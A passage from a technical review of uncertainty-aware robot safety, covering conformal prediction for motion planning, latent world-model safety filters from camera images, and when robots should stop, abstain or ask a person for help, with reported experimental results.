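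Calibrating only once made the margin far too wide with two robots, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three robots, the margin was much too narrow, and positions fell outside it four times as often as the target allowed. Retraining the forecaster in every round gave the best overall results. The calibrated methods differed too little in collisions to be ranked on them, since 1.5% of the 200 two-robot tests is only three collisions.

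Without retraining, the three-robot version slightly missed its target, and its margins started to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds. The table also counts individual positions. A safety guarantee over a trajectory depends instead on the share of whole runs with at least one position outside the margin, which is at least as high as the share of individual positions outside it.

### A guarantee for every update

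Binny and Dixit's guarantee holds only once the process has settled, and the robot may be unsafe until then. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2025) aim to make each new plan safe before the robot tries it. Using adversarially robust conformal prediction, they treat people's reaction to the new plan as if an adversary had altered the data by a limited amount, and widen the margin to cover the worst case.

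The method needs a number κ that limits how much the forecast error can grow for each metre by which the margin changes. If r is the current margin and q the threshold from the latest data, the new margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

When q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In a simulation of a drone flying among five others, the first margin r was 8 metres, the measured threshold q was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The next margin r′ was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or 3.82 metres. After five updates, the margin was about 1 metre.

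In Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' other simulation, a car had to pass a pedestrian who moved away as it came closer, a reaction the forecaster deliberately left out. They ran each plan 1,000 times before updating it. The robust margin settled at about 0.78 metres and kept at least 90% of pedestrians inside the predicted region throughout. Two versions that never updated the threshold had margins of about 0.54 metres, and their coverage fell almost to zero. A planner that recalibrated but adopted each new threshold without the correction also had coverage close to zero in the early rounds. This is probably because the car started with a very wide margin, so the pedestrian barely reacted and the forecasts looked excellent. Recalibration then produced a small margin, and the car drove much closer.

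No method had a collision in the drone test, because the other drones had learned to avoid each other and hardly reacted to changes in the margin. The robust method became more efficient as the margin shrank, with its score for progress towards the goal rising from about 1.6 to 2.68, higher than for any of the alternatives.

The proof requires a first margin that is already safe and a valid κ, which someone has to derive from limits on how strongly people react or estimate from data. The convergence theorem for the margin requires κ to be below one third, so it does not cover the drone test, although the margin did settle there. Each update has up to a 5% chance of starting from an unrepresentative calibration set, so the upper bound on the chance that this happens at least once reaches 100% after 20 updates.

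Cherenson and Panagou extended this correction to teams of robots. Errors within a team depend on each other, as the steps of one trajectory do, so each mission gets one score for each type of robot. In one simulation, teams of three ground vehicles and three drones kept formation while avoiding obstacles. With the correction, coverage stayed above the 90% target for both types. Without it, coverage dropped below the target after the first update, and fewer robots avoided collisions.

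### When the surroundings change

Traffic density, visibility and local habits can also change how people move, whatever the robot does. Rahaman and colleagues handle such changes by measuring something observable about the current conditions. In their simulation, this was the average sideways speed of the other agents over a short period. A diffusion model, which generates new samples from random noise, then produces typical forecast errors for those conditions. The planner calculates a conformal threshold from these artificial errors and adds a further margin Δ in case the generated errors differ from the real ones:

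threshold = C + Δ,

where C is the ordinary conformal threshold.

The experiments used a simulated vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, in ten environments that differed more and more from the original one. The diffusion model was trained on five of them. With the added margin, coverage met the 90% target in all ten environments and collisions were very rare. With a threshold from the original environment alone, the vehicle often collided when it followed its first plan without updating it. Constant replanning prevented many of these collisions even though coverage was still poor, so a low collision rate doesn't show that the predicted regions are valid.

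Planning took 42 milliseconds per step without the generated data and up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 samples. The simulation advanced in 125-millisecond steps, so a real vehicle might need a faster computer or less frequent updates. The size of Δ also depends on how far the generated errors can be from the real ones, and Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can determine this distance without some prior knowledge or data. Their method does not cover people's reactions to the robot, which they leave to future work.

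### Adaptive conformal inference

Another approach adjusts the margin while the robot is running. The margin grows whenever a position falls outside the predicted region and shrinks a little whenever one falls inside. Gibbs and Candès introduced this approach in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), and Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues applied it to robots in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022).

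Liang and colleagues multiply a scale factor λ for the margin by an exponential at each step:

λ ← λ · exp(κ(e − α)),

where e is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. Here κ sets the size of the adjustment. With κ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a miss widens the margin by about 9% and a hit narrows it by about 1%. One miss and nine hits cancel out exactly, so the margin stops drifting when 10% of the predictions miss.

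This approach does not require exchangeability. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that it still works when conditions change in arbitrary and unknown ways, but that its guarantee is weaker and covers only the average over the whole stream of data. For example, a robot could spend 900 steps in an empty corridor without a miss, then miss on all 100 steps through a crowd, and its average error rate would be 10%. The margin also widens only after a miss, which may be too late if the first miss is a collision.

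Liang and colleagues' experiments illustrate the method but do not measure a collision rate. In one simulated run, a planner with the adaptive margin avoided three moving obstacles, while a planner without it collided. They also check whether new forecast errors still resemble the calibration data, and switch to the adaptive rule only when the errors no longer do. Until that check detects a change, the robot keeps using the old threshold.

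## Safety filters that work from camera images

The filters for the stopping robot need its distance from the obstacle, its speed, and an equation for how braking changes them. A camera provides images instead. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. None of them is the robot's distance or speed, and nobody can write down how they will all change when the robot brakes.

Some failures are hard to define even with perfect measurements. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the example of a robot arm that must pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Reachability analysis, which finds the states from which failure is unavoidable, would need the position of every sweet, a model of how the soft bag bends and slides, and a formula for what counts as a spill. Because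 people can easily recognize a spill in a photograph, their latent safety filter learns what failure looks like from labelled images. It learns how the robot's actions change the scene from recordings.

### Reachability inside a world model

The filter has three learned parts:

- **Encoder:** compresses the camera images into a latent z.
- **Dynamics model:** predicts the next latent z′ from z and an action u.
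- **Failure classifier:** gives each latent a score ℓ(z), which is negative if the images show a failure and positive otherwise.

The encoder and the dynamics model together form the world model. The safety value of a latent is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over u of E[V(z′)] }.

This is the reachability formula from the section on shields, except that latents replace states, the classifier's score replaces the distance to the obstacle, and an average over possible outcomes replaces the worst disturbance. Even for a simple simulated car, the latent has 544 numbers, far too many for a grid, so a reinforcement learning algorithm approximates V. The algorithm trains entirely inside the world model. In the car test, each practice run started from a recorded image and lasted at most 25 steps, to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data.

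The same training produces a fallback policy, which chooses the action with the highest safety value. When the robot is running, the filter predicts the latent that the proposed action would lead to. If V at that latent is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

V gives an earlier warning than the failure classifier. In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, after the red blocks had fallen over. V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip and the arm could no longer keep them from falling. Across 50 starting positions, a policy trained with a penalty for toppling blocks failed in 36% of runs on its own and in 20% with the filter.

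For the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 movements, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. They then tested the filter on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. The policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single Skittle. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 lifts with or without it.

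The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. With one of them, it intervened too late. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to Skittles bags, while the dynamics model had only learned how a Skittles bag moves.

Their filter switches abruptly at the last moment, and it needs a new safety value for every new constraint. Later work addresses both problems. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) corrects the action smoothly, which doubled the rate of completed tasks. This requires a failure score that changes gradually, because a score that jumps between safe and unsafe makes V jump too. *AnySafe* (2025) trains one filter for many constraints, and the user chooses among them at run time by supplying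 an image of what the robot should avoid.

### Escapes that exist only in the model

A latent filter can protect only against outcomes that its world model predicts. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated car must avoid two regions, but the training runs enter only one of them. When the world model simulates driving into the other region, the car jumps to a safe place elsewhere in the next predicted image. A safety value learned from such predictions treats that region as harmless.

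*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses the word hallucination for output like this, which looks plausible but no longer matches reality. Such an error can start in the encoder, the dynamics model, or the decoder that turns latents back into images, and later stages amplify it.

These errors are hard to detect from the predicted latent alone. After its jump, the car is in an ordinary position, so the latent looks familiar. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a widely used type of world model. Over long predictions, the latents drifted towards familiar regions, where an ensemble's disagreement shrank even as the predictions became less accurate.

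### How UNISafe treats uncertainty as failure

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, therefore measures how familiar each step is, and not only where it ends. An ensemble of five or ten small networks predicts the next latent from the current latent and the action. Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution, and the uncertainty score is

u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution).

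H is a form of entropy with an exact formula for such mixtures, so the score is quick to compute. As in the earlier entropy formula for ensembles, the difference is the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

A conformal threshold ε separates familiar steps from unfamiliar ones. For a simulated block task, Seo and colleagues used 100 held-out runs. For each run, they found the score that only 5% of its steps exceeded, then set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 values. The probability is at least 95% that, in a new run under the same conditions, at least 95% of the steps will score no higher than ε. This limits false alarms on familiar steps, but it doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar step will score above ε, since the calibration data contain no such steps.

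UNISafe then counts high uncertainty as a failure by replacing the classifier's score with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. Suppose the classifier gives a latent 0.6, ε is 2 and κ is 1. If u is 1, the result is still 0.6. If u is 2.5, the result is −0.5, a failure, even though the classifier sees nothing wrong. Because training computes V from this combined score, the filter also avoids states from which the robot could no longer get back to familiar ones.

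In a test with the simulated car, the training data contained 1,000 runs that stayed clear of danger and 50 random ones. The plain latent filter classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. With 500 or more random runs, the two filters were equally accurate, so the uncertainty score helps most when the data contain few dangerous situations.

### Plucking blocks and playing Jenga

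In the block task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each method from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
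| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained with the plain filter, but the robot still failed one time in five. The version in the last row does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so it also avoids steps whose outcome is merely noisy. Its failure rate was so close to UNISafe's that the difference may be chance, but it left far more tasks unfinished. The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate, but even an imperfect separation helped here.

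Examples of failure also mattered. A version trained only on successful runs, which treated everything else as unfamiliar, failed 28% of the time.

In the hardware test, a real arm played Jenga and had to pull a block from a tower without collapsing it. Seo and colleagues trained the filter on 720 recorded runs, 90 of them failures. They then replayed the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. It collapsed again in 82% of the replays with the plain latent filter and 8% with UNISafe. Because all 50 recordings were failures, the test does not measure how often the filter would obstruct a good player. In a separate demonstration, a person controlling the arm could still tilt and extract a block freely. The tower's layout was the same throughout. The filter can flag a completely different layout as unfamiliar but cannot handle it.

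Seo and colleagues state several limits. The conformal guarantee covers the detection of familiar steps, not the safety of the whole system. The filter assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear. The ensemble is separate from the world model and may not reflect that model's real errors. A prediction can also be wrong even for a familiar step. If even the fallback policy's action would exceed the threshold, Seo and colleagues recommend that the robot stop and ask for human help.

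### Confident predictions that are wrong

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested what happens when all the networks in the ensemble make the same wrong prediction. They trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. All the networks had learned the old speed, so their predictions still matched, and UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed below its threshold until the car hit the obstacle.

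Their own filter checks each prediction against the next camera image by measuring the distance between the latent that the world model predicted and the latent that the encoder computes from the image. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recent errors into a radius, up to a fixed maximum, and the filter uses the lowest safety value it can find within that radius of the next prediction. For example, if the threshold is 0.2 and the predicted latent has a safety value of 0.5, the lowest value within the radius might be 0.4 while predictions are accurate, and the filter lets the car proceed. If the car starts to slide, the radius grows, the lowest value might fall to 0.1, and the fallback policy takes over.

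In 480 runs on a real arm, Cao and Bansal replayed recorded throws of a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the tomato was jerked out of the pan, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures. When the world model received images that were ten steps (two thirds of a second) old, the best of the other filters rescued only half as many throws as the new one. Old images look familiar to the ensemble, which gave its predictions little cause to differ.

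Disagreement can also be too high. Cao and Bansal altered the timing of the model or the images in a simulated task where an arm carries a globe past a vase. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it treated so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. Cao and Bansal's new filter completed more tasks, but it has to observe an error before it can react, which may be too late for a sudden danger. They also give no formal guarantee of safety.

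### Dangers that the camera does not show

A filter also needs images that contain the relevant information. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a real robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C, but a colour image reveals little about temperature. A filter that used only a colour camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time.

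Infrared images were useful even when they were available only during training. Kim and colleagues trained another world model to predict infrared images from colour images. Using colour images alone, the resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at widely varying temperatures. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still could not detect exactly when this was necessary.

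In their other experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A spill is easy to see once it has happened, but hard to predict without knowing whether the bottle is full. For over half of the movements that caused a spill, the colour-only world model predicted a spill probability below 20%. Kim and colleagues then used conformal prediction to set the predicted probability at which the robot had to stop pouring, with a target of missing at most 12% of spills. This threshold was 2% for the colour-only model and 24% for a model that also used a touch sensor.

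With these limits, both versions spilled rice in 14% of 50 runs with a full bottle, close to the target. With an empty bottle, the version with the touch sensor allowed the harmless pour in 60% of runs, and the colour-only version did so in 18%. Calibration had made the colour-only filter about as safe as the one with the touch sensor, but it now refused most safe actions.

### What the latent leaves out

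An encoder can also discard information that the camera recorded. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) construct an extreme case in which the latent model makes no prediction errors and every signal computed from the latent indicates safety, while the physical system becomes increasingly unsafe. No monitor that works from the latent can detect this, whether it measures disagreement or prediction error. They also prove that a latent barrier function can still guarantee safety if the discarded part of the motion decays on its own. The barrier then needs one margin for errors in the latent model and another for how much safety varies among states that the encoder maps to the same latent.

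In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured how many safe actions a filter must refuse because of the latent it uses. They sorted recorded actions into cells with similar latents and similar commands. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of these safe actions to reject every recorded hazard. If 300 of 1,000 safe actions are in such cells, the filter must refuse at least 30% of the safe actions.

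The test used a simulated maze in which a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block sits at a random position and appears only in the camera images. The filter checks five pushes at a time and brakes if it refuses them. The five pushes are hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during them or during the braking that would follow.

The study compared three latents. The planner latent comes from a world model trained without safety labels, the jointly trained latent from a world model that also learned to predict those labels, and the safety latent from a separate encoder trained only on the labels. Each filter used a small classifier on its latent, with a conformal threshold meant to accept at most 2% of hazards.

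| Latent | Overlap | Safe actions refused | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 96–97% | 30% | 1.8% | 15% |
| Jointly trained | 94–96% | 32% | 2.1% | 12% |
| Safety | 44–46% | 16% | 2.1% | 3% |

The trained classifiers can give different outputs within a cell, which is why they rejected far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests. The overlap also depends on cell size. With twice as many latent cells, it fell to about 85% for the planner latent and 37% for the safety latent.

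The filter on the planner latent accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. It still met the overall 2% limit because the walls caused most of the hazards. Mootz and colleagues tested both filters on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The planner-latent filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, which confirmed that its latent had lost information about the block. The safety-latent filter got both scenes right in 86% of pairs. The block was clearly visible in the images, but a world model can learn to predict its own next latent well without keeping information about the block.

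Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. With the safety-latent filter, it still reached 72%, and collisions fell to 7%. The planner-latent filter reduced collisions further, to about 4%, but the ball reached only 39% of the goals because the filter kept stopping it.

These results come from one simulated maze with one world model. The conformal limit applies to random actions like those in the recordings, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to the planner's own actions for future work. A separate encoder can't recover anything the camera never recorded, such as the temperature of the wax.

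### AEGIS: turning images back into geometry

AEGIS takes a different approach. Instead of judging safety from a latent, it extracts an obstacle's position and shape from the images and applies an ordinary control barrier function. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, designed it as a layer that can be added to an existing vision-language-action model (VLA) without retraining. It works in five steps:

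1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one obstacle most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector finds that obstacle in the image.
3. Depth cameras supply a cloud of 3D points on its surface. AEGIS removes stray points and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest.
4. Another ellipsoid represents the robot's gripper, and the barrier function h is based on the distance between the two.
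5. The filter changes the VLA's command as little as possible while keeping dh/dt ≥ −10h.

The correction itself takes 0.36 milliseconds per step. Hu and colleagues proved that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right object and both ellipsoids enclose what they represent. Most of the difficulty of working from images is in meeting those conditions.

SafeLIBERO, the benchmark built to test AEGIS, adds obstacles to 16 simulated household tasks from LIBERO. It has 32 scenarios with 50 episodes each. The table shows the results for the VLA π0.5, first when the arm could shift its gripper but not rotate it, and then when it could do both.

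| Method | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, shifting only | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| With AEGIS, shifting only | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| π0.5, full movement | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| With AEGIS, full movement | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The robot completed more tasks with AEGIS partly because it no longer knocked over obstacles that then hid the object it needed. A completed task may still include a collision, because collisions did not end an episode. But on the longest tasks with full movement, AEGIS lowered the completion rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can move the arm to positions that are rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high ones, where the VLA may behave erratically.

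Even with the filter, the robot collided with something in 22% to 31% of episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute this mainly to perception errors: the system picked the wrong obstacle, misjudged its position, or removed too many points and made the ellipsoid too small. The barrier function also protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things. If a room contains a chair and a glass door and the vision-language model names only the chair, the door gets no ellipsoid and the filter will let the gripper move into it.

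*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists results for eight scenarios from one group of tasks. AEGIS avoided collisions in 32% to 100% of episodes, depending on the scenario. The paper's own method averaged 84% across the eight, compared with 75% for AEGIS, but its episodes were about 50% longer.

Hu and colleagues also ran AEGIS on a real arm in two tasks with various obstacles. They report that the arm avoided obstacles that π0.5 hit without the filter, but they don't give the number of trials or the collision rate.

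## Acting on uncertainty: slow down, stop, abstain or ask

An uncertainty estimate makes a robot safer only if it changes what the robot does. The robot can carry on, slow down, stop, ignore a doubtful prediction or ask a person. The best choice depends on how serious each mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

### When to stop

Suppose that harm costs H, stopping costs C, and continuing leads to harm with probability p. Continuing then has an expected cost of pH, so the robot should stop when pH > C, or

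p > C/H.

If hitting a person is treated as 10,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the robot should stop whenever the probability that a person is in the way exceeds about 0.01%. It should therefore stop even when it is 99.98% sure that the way is clear.

Few models are calibrated well enough for this. The deep ensemble that Zamyatin and colleagues tested had an average calibration error of 0.007 on clean images, 70 times the threshold. Checking calibration at this level also takes a lot of data. In 10,000 cases with a stated risk of 0.01% each, an engineer should expect about one harmful outcome. If the true risk were three times as high, the engineer would still have a 20% chance of seeing no more than one.

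Slowing down can be better than continuing or stopping. Suppose it adds a loss of 0.2 and removes 90% of the risk. The expected loss is then 0.2 + 1,000p, compared with 10,000p for continuing and 1 for stopping. The robot should continue if p is below about 0.002%, slow down if p is between 0.002% and 0.08%, and stop if p is higher. Slowing down also gives the camera more time to get a better view.

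### Three ways to weigh a rare accident

Minimizing expected cost is one of several possible rules. A chance constraint limits the probability of failure, and conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst outcomes. Suppose a warehouse robot has three options:

| Option | Possible outcome | Expected cost | Probability of contact | Average cost of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past a shelf | 5% chance of a scrape costing 10 | 0.5 | 5% | 10 |
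| Cross in front of a forklift | 0.5% chance of a crash costing 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 100 |
| Wait | Certain delay costing 2 | 2 | 0% | 2 |

The shelf has the lowest expected cost. If the designer allows at most a 1% chance of contact and then picks the remaining option with the lowest expected cost, the robot crosses in front of the forklift. If the designer minimizes the average cost of the worst 1% of outcomes, the robot waits.

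The chance constraint gives the worst result here because it treats a scrape and a crash alike. A separate, stricter limit for crashes would fix that. Conditional value at risk takes severity into account, but it still needs a good estimate of the crash probability. If that estimate were 0.005% instead of 0.5%, the forklift option's worst-case average would drop to 1, and the robot would cross.

### Letting a vision model abstain

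In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is high enough. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines the latter as

R = E[ℓ · g] / E[g],

where g is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it abstains, and ℓ is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

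An evaluator draws a risk-coverage curve by sorting the predictions by confidence, keeping the most confident share c, and calculating the error rate among them for each value of c. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) does this for a medical vision model. The numbers below are an invented example for a robot's obstacle detector, tested on 1,000 images.

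| Coverage | Answers | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| 90% | 900 | 27 | 3% |
| 70% | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 25% | 250 | 5 | 2% |

Abstaining on the least certain 30% of images removes most of the errors. The five remaining errors could be glass doors that the detector confidently labels as open floor. Raising the confidence threshold further removes correct answers but not these errors, so the error rate rises among the images the detector still labels.

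Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets as the average selective risk over all coverage levels. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that this area gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. For example, suppose a model makes one error in 100 predictions. If the error is the most confident prediction, the area is 0.052. If it is the second most confident, the area is 0.042, a fifth lower, although the model has hardly improved.

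The paper's alternative counts wrong answers as a share of all inputs, including those on which the model abstains. In the same example, the resulting area changes by only 1%. The alternative also suits robots better because it reflects how often the robot would act on a wrong answer.

A robot moving at 2 m/s still has to choose an action when its detector abstains, whereas a clinic can pass a doubtful image to a specialist. A detector that processes ten images per second and abstains on 1% of them leaves six gaps a minute. The robot can cover a one-frame gap with its previous estimate, but it has to slow down during a longer one.

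### KnowNo: asking a person to choose

A robot can also ask for help. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that get their plans from a large language model. Their example is a robot that has to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Choosing the metal bowl could start a fire. KnowNo works in four steps:

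1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model assigns a probability to each letter. Comparing letters avoids a bias that depends on how many words a plan takes to describe.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a conformal threshold, set using tasks with known answers.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person chooses or stops the robot.

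Suppose the threshold is 0.15. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot asks. If the plastic bowl gets 0.90, the robot goes ahead.

For a task with several steps, calibration uses the lowest probability that the model assigned to any correct step. This gives each task a single score, as with the pedestrian trajectories in the section on conformal prediction. Ren and colleagues proved that the robot then completes at least the chosen share of tasks. In simulation and on real robots, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

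The proof assumes that people answer correctly, that the robot can carry out whatever they choose, and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. If the robot asks for help in 40% of tasks and people give the wrong answer in 10% of those cases, the completion rate can fall 4 percentage points below the guarantee.

The guarantee also treats all failures alike. With a target success rate of 85%, up to 15% of tasks may fail, and some of those failures could involve the metal bowl. Lowering the permitted failure rate to 0.01% would require at least 9,999 calibration tasks, compared with the 400 that Ren and colleagues used.

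### Choosing between acting, asking and learning

In practice, a robot may understand an instruction perfectly and still be unable to carry it out. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, address this with uncertainty-aware policy steering. The policy proposes ten action sequences, and a world model predicts what the camera would see after each one. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words and compares them with the instruction. It can also choose "none of the above". A conformal threshold then determines which options remain:

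- **One action:** the robot carries it out.
- **Several options:** the robot asks what the person meant.
- **Only "none of the above":** a person takes over, and the robot later trains on the correction.

Yuan and colleagues found that the vision-language model was overconfident when it judged the proposals directly. For example, a person might ask the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If all ten proposals use the right-hand hole, the model tends to approve them without accounting for the possibility that the person is left-handed. They therefore had the model list the possible meanings of the request and estimate the probability of each before judging the proposals.

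In a test of the method, a real robot arm had to put a cup into one of two bins. The table shows the results of 20 trials with ambiguous instructions.

| Version | Succeeded | Acted and failed | Requested help instead of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forewarn, an earlier uncalibrated method | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Calibrated, with questions | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| The same, after training on corrections | 16 | 4 | 0 |

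With calibration and the ability to ask questions, the robot's wrong actions fell from eight to two. Training on corrections then raised the success rate, but the robot stopped asking for help and acted wrongly four times. These counts are too small to conclude that training made the robot overconfident, but the success rate alone would not have revealed the change.

People intervened in 6% of steps, averaged over all the cup trials. They intervened in 10% when they watched constantly and took over at will, and in 16% when the robot requested help whenever an ensemble of policies disagreed. Policies can disagree about how to grasp a cup even if every proposed grasp would work, so disagreement triggers many unnecessary requests.

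The guarantee assumes that the world model predicts every outcome correctly and that the descriptions are accurate. As the previous section showed, world models can predict escapes that do not exist, and in that case the vision-language model would approve an action based on a false description.

### INSIGHT: spotting trouble during a movement

Both methods choose among whole steps of a task, but a robot can also run into problems partway through a movement. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) studies π0-FAST, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that produces each short movement as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. For every token, the method calculates the negative log-probability of the chosen token, the entropy of the distribution over possible tokens, and estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A small network processes these values in order to determine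 whether the robot should request help, using their sequence across tokens.

One version learned from labels for every step, and another only from whether each episode succeeded. On a real arm in familiar conditions, the version with step labels was right on about 89% of steps and caught 78% of the steps where the robot needed help. The version with episode labels caught only 19% of them. Conformal thresholds on a single uncertainty score per step were right only about half the time.

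The more sensitive version requested help in 47% of steps in failed episodes, compared with 10% for the other version, but it also interrupted successful episodes more often, in 5% of steps compared with 1%. A step was labelled as needing help if the proposed action did not advance the task, so the labels measure progress rather than danger. Karli and colleagues acknowledge that labelling every step also takes time and involves subjective judgement.

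### Failure detectors for vision-language-action models

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that uses a VLA's internal features instead of its token probabilities. A small network learns from successful and failed attempts at several tasks, and produces a failure score at each step of a new attempt. If the score exceeds a threshold, the robot can stop or call a person. A conformal method sets the threshold so that at most a chosen share of successful attempts triggers an alarm, provided they resemble the calibration attempts.

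Averaged over four combinations of model and simulator, the better version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.78 (0.5 is chance) on tasks it wasn't trained on. The best alternative reached 0.74, and measures based on token probabilities reached 0.54 to 0.62. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step.

Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026), in *SentryVLA*, retested that version on four groups of simulated tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, its AUROC ranged from 0.93 in one group to 0.51, about chance, in another. Their own detector, which measures how far the model's internal state is from those in normal runs, reached only 0.58 in the group where the retested version scored 0.51. Lyu and colleagues calculated the AUROC within each task, so telling harder tasks from easier ones did not raise a detector's score. Keller and colleagues' uncertainty scores also did much worse when compared within a single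 task.

Both detectors need example runs to learn from. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a method that needs no training and uses successful runs only to set its alarm threshold. It makes four copies of the VLA, each with small random changes to some of the weights, and measures how much the actions proposed by the original and the copies differ. All five models start from the same random noise, so any disagreement comes from the weight changes.

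In 6,000 simulated attempts with altered objects, positions or surroundings, the perturbation method had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.74 for a novelty detector that looks for unfamiliar internal features. The novelty detector did better on a real arm, scoring 0.95 against 0.86, when a policy that had learned to pick up a green cup was tested with a black one. The paper suggests that unfamiliarity is more closely related to failure in a single, fairly fixed task.

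Lyu and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot acts on an alarm. They gave a real arm tasks at the edge of its workspace, where the unmonitored policy triggered the arm's protective stop in all 20 trials. With the monitor, the robot paused before reaching the dangerous region in 16 trials and triggered the protective stop in the other four. Because the test used only tasks that led to a protective stop without the monitor, it doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt normal work.

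### How averaging hides a short spike

How a detector combines its scores over time can matter as much as the scores themselves. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged OpenVLA's token entropy over each attempt at a group of long tasks and got an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

Suppose a failed attempt has an entropy of 0.5 for 450 steps and 2.0 for the 50 steps in which the robot fumbles its grasp, while a successful attempt stays at 0.7 except for one harmless spike to 3.0. The highest average over any 50 consecutive steps correctly ranks the failed attempt as riskier, at 2.0 compared with about 0.75. The average over the whole attempt ranks the successful one as riskier, at about 0.7 compared with 0.65, and so does the highest single value, at 3.0 compared with 2.0.

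On the long tasks, this kind of moving window raised the AUROC to 0.70. Giving more weight to moments when the robot's commands reversed direction, and to the action dimensions that mattered most, raised it to 0.84. Taking the maximum did worse than averaging.

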